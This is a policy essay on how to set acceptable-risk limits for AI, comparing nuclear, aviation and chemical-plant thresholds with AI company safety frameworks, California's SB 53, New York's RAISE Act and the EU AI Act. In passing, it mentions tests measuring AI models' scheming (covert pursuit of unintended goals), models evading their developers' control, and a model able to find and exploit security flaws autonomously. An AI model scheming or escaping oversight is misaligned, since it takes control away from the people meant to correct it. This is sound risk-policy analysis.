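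Suppose a filter would prevent one expected death a year, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. The company would have to install the filter if it cost $5 million a year, and probably also at $15 million, because the law is deliberately weighted towards safety, but not at $500 million. HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under ALARP, a company in the middle band can't declare a problem solved and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk, since if a cheaper filter became available next year, the company would have a new duty to install it.

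HSE's bands describe one person's risk of death, which makes them hard to apply to a product with 700 million weekly users. If each user faced a risk of 1 in a million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, about 700 would die every year. At 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for the public, 70,000 would die. A limit for AI would therefore need to restrict total deaths as well as the risk to each person.

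### The case against the analogy

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers and officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, participants saw two main difficulties in copying those industries' limits. AI systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Some participants objected that nuclear power was still new when experts began to discuss limits for it.

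A young industry can decide how many deaths would be too many before it can predict how many it will cause. But to show that it meets that limit, it needs a way to estimate its risk. Nuclear engineers could estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. AI developers have no such parts to test, so they could adopt a nuclear limit and still be unable to show that they met it.

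AI's generality is perhaps the more serious difficulty. The FAA can divide its limit among about 100 types of failure because an airliner has one job and engineers know most of the ways it can go wrong. A chatbot gives medical advice, writes software and talks to lonely people, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. Participants at the summit also warned against applying the same standard to every danger, since cybercrime is established and well documented, while the risks from AI systems acting on their own are much newer.

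### Russell's factor of millions

When Stuart Russell, the AI professor, calls for systems "millions of times safer", he is applying a risk limit from another field to human extinction. Transformer reports that he compared the risk with asteroid strikes and nuclear reactors. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) gives more detail. Russell said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. By contrast, he said, some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and their engineers had told him 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

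The factor of 10 million doesn't follow from those numbers, because 70% is only 7 million times one in 10 million. It fits the comparison with asteroids, because The New World gives Russell's acceptable risk of extinction as one in 100 million, and a 10% risk is 10 million times that.

The nuclear limit is a risk per year, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually cover the chance that it ever happens, or happens by some date. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 0.4% a year, or roughly 390,000 times the nuclear limit of one in 100 million. David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction to 5–8% in January 2026. Even 5%, spread over the same period, is about 70,000 times the limit.

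Russell's factor is therefore probably too large by one or two orders of magnitude, but even the corrected factor is enormous. To stay within one in 100 million a year until 2100, the total chance of extinction would have to be below about one in 1.35 million. The main dispute is over the estimates themselves. Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from its design and from tests of its parts, whereas a figure such as 25% is one person's judgement, so comparing it with a nuclear limit will not persuade someone who gives such judgements no weight.

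Russell's policy depends less on these estimates than his slogan does. In a September 2026 NDTV interview, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argues that developers should have to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Under such a rule, a developer who could not estimate the risk would fail, just like one whose estimate was too high. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* shares Russell's alarm but warns against regulators asking companies for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

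### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Some regulators let the permitted frequency fall as the number of deaths per accident rises. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch rule for hazardous sites in which F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, must fall with the square of N:

F(N) ≤ 1 / (1,000 × N²)

An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be a hundred times rarer. A less steep line would require it to be only ten times rarer, keeping the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths constant.

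| Deaths in one accident | Dutch rule | Gentler line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in a million per year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

One argument for the steeper line is that a disaster does damage that the same number of separate deaths would not. It can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town, and people may lose trust in the authorities. The objection is that someone who dies in a large accident loses no more than someone who dies alone. The money a regulator makes a company spend on preventing one rare disaster could sometimes save more people if it were spent on preventing ordinary accidents.

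Checking these curves only for points above the line can also give odd results, as the statisticians Evans and Verlander argued in 1997. Under the gentler line, a plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in a million. The plant is 10% over the line, although it causes only 0.00011 expected deaths a year. A second plant, whose risk lies exactly on the line from 10 deaths to 1,000, passes with about five times as many expected deaths, so a regulator using this test would close the safer plant.

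Regulators designed such lines for chemical plants and reactors, and extending them to human extinction gives unusable figures. For an event that kills eight billion people, the Dutch rule would allow about one occurrence in 6 × 10²² years, and the gentler line about one in 80 trillion years. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is far more permissive than either. It amounts to 80 expected deaths a year worldwide, not counting the loss of all later generations.

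### Weighing costs against benefits

Economists usually prefer to set the limit by comparing the cost of each reduction in risk with its benefit. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 deaths a year. Its developer could reduce them to 20 for $50 million, then to 5 for another $120 million, and then to 1 for another $200 million. These steps cost about $0.6 million, $8 million and $50 million per death prevented. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the developer should take the first two steps, and the acceptable level is five deaths a year. That level could change if a safeguard became cheaper. ALARP might well require the third step too, depending on whether a judge thought a cost of five times the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

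Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this kind of reasoning to extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like, after which they keep their wealth and the danger ends. They should continue for as long as:

g > δ × v

Here g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. The right-hand side is then 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

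How soon that happens depends on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before it (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

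A one-in-three chance of extinction is an astonishing risk for a cost-benefit analysis to recommend, and the recommendation disappears if the assumptions change a little. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side starts at 12% and people should never use the AI. Jones also finds that otherwise cautious people should accept much larger risks if AI cures diseases, because they are then trading a chance of dying for a chance of living longer, and longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

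The model helps show which assumptions people disagree about when they reach different conclusions. It can't supply a limit without a value for δ, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that people can end the danger by switching the AI off, which they could not do after losing control. Its calculation is for a typical person, so it doesn't account for how the growth is distributed, even though extinction would affect everyone.

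### What people accept and what they say they accept

Another approach is to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr looked at activities such as flying, driving, hunting and using electricity, and compared their deaths per hour of exposure with their benefits, measured in money. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times as much risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

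By Starr's reasoning, one AI system may need two very different risk limits, depending on whether people chose the risk. The limit could be 1,000 times stricter for patients in a hospital that criminals shut down with a chatbot's help than for someone who asks the same chatbot about painkillers.

Starr's method assumes that people know the risks and have real alternatives. Drivers may accept the dangers of a road only because there is no train. The method also assumes that society approves of the risks it already bears. A group led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this second assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power, and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants thought that many of the current risks were too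 high. They would tolerate more risk from beneficial and voluntary activities, as Starr had found, but they also cared about whether a danger was familiar, controllable or dreadful. Many of them belonged to a civic organisation or were married to a member, so the sample was not representative of the public.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that put similar questions about AI to 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of even 50 years. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That refusal is much more cautious than any row of Jones's table, although the survey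 offered a different trade and its "catastrophe" need not mean extinction.

Aviation-level safety is hard to turn into a limit because the respondents who wanted it might have meant aviation's risk per flight or its total deaths per year. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight and the worldwide total at about 150 deaths a year. If a chatbot had the same risk per conversation, a trillion conversations a year would cause about 33,000 deaths. Holding AI to aviation's yearly total would be more than 200 times as strict.

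The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title is his estimate of how much riskier AI is than flying. He doesn't show the calculation, but he compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which suggests he multiplied aviation's 150 yearly deaths by 4,000 to get 600,000. Most of those would be expected deaths from a catastrophe that may never happen, so the comparison depends on forecasts as uncertain as Russell's.

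Survey respondents can also demand safety without giving anything up. Those who supported a 50-year delay didn't have to forgo a medicine or a pay rise. Behaviour shows what people will give up for safety, but they often act without knowing the risks or having a choice. Surveys let people object to risks they can't avoid, but people can answer without considering what would be lost by removing those risks.

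### Comparison with what the system replaces

A limit can also come from comparing a system with whoever does the job now, which is the reasoning behind marginal risk. Human drivers in the US kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car that kills fewer people per mile would reduce deaths wherever it replaced a human driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths than allowing cars that drive only slightly better than people.

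Many people want a larger margin. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people they surveyed in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Prejudice against machines may partly explain this, but there are better reasons for wanting a larger margin. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that barely beats it would be more dangerous than a careful driver. Cars running the same software also share its faults, so one bad update could make thousands of them fail at once.

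Comparing error rates per task can mislead when a system is so cheap that people do the task more often. If a chatbot made half as many dosing errors per question as a pharmacist but people asked it ten times as many questions, it would make five times as many errors in total. Whether this is worse depends on how many of the extra users would otherwise have guessed the dose and how many would have called a pharmacist.

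Like marginal risk, this method gives no guidance on loss of control, because there is no earlier harm to compare with. It is useful for driving, diagnosis and drug doses, but not for the failures that worry Russell most.

### Dividing one limit among many systems

A limit on risk to society as a whole has to be converted into a limit for each system before a developer can use it. For example, if society will accept one expected death a year from chatbots, and people have a trillion interactions with them a year, the limit for each chatbot is one expected death per trillion interactions.

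If ten companies divide those trillion interactions equally, the allowance per interaction stays the same, but each company may cause only a tenth of a death a year. If each company handles a trillion interactions, the allowance per interaction also falls to a tenth. If a developer then divides its allowance among types of failure, as the FAA did, the allowance for each type is smaller still.

| Arrangement | Allowed deaths per interaction |
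|---|---|
| One system with a trillion interactions a year | 1 in a trillion |
| Ten systems with a trillion interactions each | 1 in 10 trillion |
| The same ten systems, each with 100 types of failure | 1 in a quadrillion for each type |

Most failures don't kill anyone, so the permitted failure rate is higher than the permitted death rate. If one wrong dose in 10,000 led to a death, the last row would allow one wrong dose in 100 billion interactions. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 billion trials without a wrong dose to demonstrate that rate.

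Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because some failures are much easier to prevent than others. Koessler and colleagues discuss how to split a single limit among several risk scenarios, and a developer could give most of the allowed risk to the scenarios that are hardest to prevent. A regulator could also give a larger share to a system that does more good, but every company would then claim that its own system qualifies.

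German railway engineers have a rule that accounts for the risk from other technologies. They start from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 5,000 a year, among older children. They assume that a person is in contact with up to 20 technical systems and allow each one a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule works only if someone has counted the systems correctly. If ten AI companies have already used up the allowance and an eleventh enters the market, the ten must reduce their shares or the total will exceed the limit.

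Companies could also increase the total risk they are allowed by applying the limit to each release separately. A developer that replaced its model every two months, and allowed each model one expected death over its lifetime, would permit six expected deaths a year while appearing to respect a limit of one. A yearly limit on the developer's whole operation avoids this, but someone outside the company still has to track the industry's total.

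### Who may set the limit

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that all the relevant and affected groups, including regulators, users and developers, should decide how much residual risk to tolerate. It then describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's makers didn't intend, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. It suggests that the remaining risk may be part of what the developer accepts, but in that case the people who would suffer if the scheming succeeded have not agreed to that risk.

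Getting consent from everyone exposed to a risk would be impossible. If each person could veto any risk to themselves, a single objector could forbid everyone else to drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker condition, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A farmer with no internet connection less clearly benefits from a race to build superintelligence, and compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

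HSE's stricter limit for imposed risks and Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary activities are both practical responses to the problem that some people haven't consented to the risks they face. Both lower the acceptable level of risk for those people but leave open who should choose that level.

Developers know their systems best, but they have an interest in a high limit on acceptable risk. Competition can push a company to accept more risk even when its leaders would prefer otherwise. Fortune (2026) quotes Russell saying that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. The public also seems to distrust companies. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and when they had to choose, 74% worried more about too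 little regulation than about too much.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and in an interview with NDTV, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence". Voters can remove an elected government that exposes them to a risk, but a model released in California can also harm people in Kenya, who have no vote there. Extinction would affect everyone alive, and no existing body represents all of them.

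Participants at the Paris summit wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public all to have a continuing say. The OECD's account warns that a numerical limit can hide how much it depends on value judgements. For example, a limit of "one in a million" sounds like a finding, so people may not ask who chose it.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits indirectly while risk estimates are still poor. A company would first define risk thresholds, which state how much harm it would accept and how likely that harm may be. It would use these to help set capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern what people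 care about, but capability thresholds are easier to check because a developer can test what a model can do.

This invented example shows how a company could turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold. Suppose the company decides that its model may add at most one expected death a year through a certain kind of biological attack, which would kill 10,000 people. The model may then raise the yearly probability of such an attack by up to 1 in 10,000. If about 100 people seriously attempt one each year, the model may raise each person's chance of success by up to one in a million. If that chance is already one in a million without AI, a model reaches the capability threshold when it doubles the chance.

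Safeguards change the threshold. If identity checks kept 90 of the 100 attackers away from the model, the model could raise each remaining attacker's chance of success by one in 100,000, to eleven times the original level, before the company reached its limit.

The result is only as reliable as the intermediate estimates. If an attacker's chance of success without AI were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the model could raise it by only 10% before reaching the threshold, and no existing trial could detect such a small difference. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 nearly doubled participants' scores on a written plan. These trials come close to measuring the increase in an attacker's chance of success, but doubling the score on a plan is not the same as doubling the chance of killing 10,000 people. Most of the expert guesswork goes into converting one into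 the other.

Koessler and colleagues know this, so they don't want companies to let risk estimates determine decisions yet. They think risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if the estimates become reliable. In the meantime, writing down the risk threshold lets outsiders see what a capability threshold is supposed to achieve and object if the two don't match. If a company publishes only the capability threshold, outsiders have to guess its purpose. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework stated no explicit risk tolerance, and recommended that the company give the largest risk it would accept as a probability and an amount of harm.

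## Thresholds in company policies and laws

By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but none had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. Legislators in California and New York had defined a catastrophe by deaths and dollar damage without stating how unlikely it must be. The EU requires companies to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but largely leaves them to define "acceptable". A developer cannot determine from any one of these rules how much harm its systems may cause.

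### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The three companies set fairly similar thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons but describe the resulting harm differently.

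| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can... | Harm the company has in mind | How likely the harm may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The most severe kinds, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause it |
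| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Severe", with no figure | No limit stated |

Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to added expected harm, comes closest to a limit on marginal risk. But it includes no amount, so a reader can't tell whether a model that added 50 expected deaths a year would cross the threshold.

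OpenAI is the most specific about severity. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk, but the framework gives no figure for the probability of harm that may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

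Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. It recommends that developers whose models reach this threshold make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such an event. If the event would kill ten million people, a model that raised its yearly probability by one in a million would add 10 expected deaths a year, while one that raised it by one in 1,000 would add 10,000. The word "significantly" is too vague to determine which of these increases is too large.

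OpenAI also restricts which harms count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The last condition excludes gradual, reversible damage, however large. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same revision. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. A model could therefore have a serious manipulation problem under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

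Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to setting a risk limit. It described safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

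Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The company may go ahead partly because its models add little to a risk that other companies are already creating. If that argument is a major part of the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

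This procedure can approve a large risk if the benefits look larger, so passing it doesn't mean that a danger is solved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in terms of expected harm, claiming, for example, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". But Anthropic has not published the level of expected harm it would have considered too high, so an outsider who accepts all of its evidence could still disagree about whether the level is acceptable.

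### Scores for stating a risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

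Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest risk it would accept. The strictest item requires a fully quantified tolerance, expressed as a probability multiplied by an amount of harm, and companies scored 0% on it. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

The researchers also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. A company could therefore fix much of its governance by imitation but would find no good example of a risk limit to copy.

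These scores rate what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They based their ideal on a risk management framework that one of them had helped propose, so a company that controlled risk well by another method could score badly. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy the company replaced two months after the study appeared.

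The argument for an explicit risk tolerance is stronger than the scores. A company that states no limit still accepts some risk, and it sets the amount implicitly when it decides its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can't examine that amount and may not notice if it grows. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic publishes its changes, so anyone can compare the two wordings, but they don't show whether the company now accepts more or fewer expected deaths.

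### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

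On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the full cyber capabilities. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

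Crossing the threshold didn't prevent the model's release, but it changed the conditions. The threshold describes the model's full abilities, while the refusals and access limits reduce exposure to them and could in principle reduce the expected harm to almost nothing. But without a numerical limit on the remaining harm, outsiders can't tell how effective the restrictions have to be. A filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests might meet the requirements of OpenAI's framework or fall far short of them.

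A capability threshold can also be too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model must be able to automate attacks to reach the framework's High level for cyber capabilities, although AI could give human attackers an enormous advantage before it can work without them. Based on the figures in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, if the success rate of ransomware attacks on large companies rose from 50% to 60%, it would add $20 billion a year in costs, even if people carried out every attack.

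According to the same commentary, the risk is lower if people can use a model only through the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract attention before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. Withdrawing it doesn't help if the first attack is already a disaster, or if anyone can download the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk mainly by severity. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

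The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

These amounts are far below OpenAI's. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be a catastrophe under Californian law but not a "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document, published in May, how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's rules. Anthropic likewise deals with the statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" outside its own policy, which uses the term in its plain meaning.

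SB 53 describes the probability of a catastrophic risk only as "foreseeable and material", and it sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. So although the law defines catastrophic risk by severity, companies choose the capability thresholds. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because violations of a vague framework are hard to prove.

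New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same definition. The version passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it also forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which didn't set a numerical limit either, but which a court could have used to decide that a risk was too high.

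The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. Suppose a chatbot's wrong doses killed one person a day. The 365 deaths a year would be seven times the statutory number, but each incident would involve only one. Now suppose another model created a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone would use its help to kill 60 people with a nerve agent. That is 0.006 expected deaths a year, about a sixty-thousandth as many, yet it would be a catastrophic risk if a court considered the chance material. (The wrong doses would probably fall outside the definition even if they killed 60 people at once, because a mistaken answer is not one of the three kinds of conduct.)

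The statute doesn't define "incident," so whether some cases meet the threshold depends on how people count them. If a model acting without supervision extorted $4 million from each of 500 companies, the total would be $2 billion. That is twice the statutory amount if the attacks count as one incident, but each attack falls far below it if they are counted separately.

The single-incident test has two sensible justifications. Courts can already deal with many individual injuries through ordinary liability law, whereas a company that caused a disaster might be unable to compensate its victims. A single large event is also easier to recognise and attribute than a slight increase in harm across millions of conversations. California's duty to report incidents goes somewhat further than its definition of catastrophic risk, since developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person.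 However, a developer could still comply fully with SB 53 without examining the harm that its system does to users one at a time.

### Acceptable risk in the EU

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must manage each hazard until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The same applies to the overall residual risk of the system. This standard has no single-incident test, so many small harms can count towards the total. But the Act doesn't specify an acceptable level, and in many cases the provider makes the judgement itself. (The Act's outright bans work differently, and Gasiola and colleagues read them as putting severity first.)

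General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

To make this determination, signatories define tiers for each main risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must exceed the model's current capabilities. Signatories must then explain why their use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable, and they must allow a safety margin.

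The companies' own frameworks mostly lack that justification. To give it, a developer must connect what a model can do with how much risk is tolerable, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. The Code also requires estimates of probability and severity, but allows them to be qualitative. Two signatories could both describe a harm as unlikely and its impact as high, yet have in mind expected harms that differ a thousandfold.

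The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI must therefore assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

### Limiting capability or limiting harm

Developers can defend capability thresholds by arguing, as Koessler and colleagues do, that abilities are easier to test than harm. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on AI risk to the speed of technological change, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a threshold has been passed. A risk estimate made on such an uncertain basis could give false reassurance. A company under commercial pressure could also adjust the assumptions until the result fell below its limit.

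But capabilities have proved harder to measure than this defence assumes. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The current version of that threshold looks more precise. AI capabilities can cross it by improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. If a normal year multiplied a measure of effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. This doubling may be the most exact number in Anthropic's policy, but it measures the speed of progress rather than harm.

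Even so, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 5 November 2026 the outside evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for automated research, though it called this assessment uncertain. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, but an outsider who read only one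 of them would be misled.

METR's review also shows that a model can plausibly cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. That is acceptable for an early warning, which should come before the danger, but it means that crossing a threshold can't establish that a problem has become unacceptable. Staying below a threshold can't establish that the problem is solved either, because a model that never approaches a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks can still cause many deaths through bad medical advice.

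In late November OpenAI proposed limits on how far any company's AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies could probably compare perplexity more easily than expected deaths. But choosing a sensible limit on it would require estimating how better prediction leads to dangerous abilities and how those lead to harm, and developers consider these estimates too unreliable to use directly.

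Capability thresholds are a practical way to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but, as critics say, they don't show when those safeguards are sufficient. A developer could also publish a risk tolerance without claiming that its estimates are precise. For example, OpenAI could state how much yearly damage it would tolerate from attacks using Astra and give a range for the damage it expects. Outsiders could then challenge the limit and the estimate separately.

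## Trivial harms repeated over very many interactions

Company thresholds and the single-incident tests in American law are about severe events, so they usually miss a failure that costs each victim almost nothing. In a widely used system, such failures can still add up to a lot of harm. Suppose a chatbot sometimes misreads a request, and the user loses a minute typing it again. If this happens once in 10,000 interactions, the cost over a trillion interactions is:

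1,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 minute = 100 million minutes ≈ 190 person-years

A person-year here is a year's worth of minutes lost by many people. A trillion interactions is realistic. Angell and colleagues cite 2 billion prompts a day for ChatGPT alone, and at that rate a trillion takes about 16 months.

### A wasted minute and a lost minute of life

Suppose the same chatbot has another failure that causes one expected death over the trillion interactions, and the person who dies would have lived for another 40 years. If wasting a minute were as bad as losing a minute of life, the trivial failure would do nearly five times as much harm as the fatal one. Few people would accept that, since someone who retypes a question is still alive and only mildly annoyed. Let w be the badness of a wasted minute as a fraction of the badness of a lost minute of life. The trivial failure does more harm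 if:

190 × w > 40, or w > 0.21

A developer can measure how often the chatbot misreads requests and how long users take to recover, but no test of the chatbot will reveal w. Putting both harms into dollars gives a way to compare them, but it makes the ranking depend on how much the chatbot's users earn, which is a strange reason to consider lost time worse than a death. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the trivial failure is worse whenever users' time is worth more than 10 cents a minute, or $6 an hour. At $15 an hour the lost time costs $25 million, and at $3 an hour it costs $5 million.

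Less obvious choices also affect the result. People sleep for about a third of their lives but use chatbots only when awake. Counting only waking hours reduces the 40 lost years to about 27, and the critical value of w falls from 0.21 to 0.14. (Whether small losses to different people can add up to something worse than a death at all is a separate moral question.)

### Limits per interaction and limits on the total

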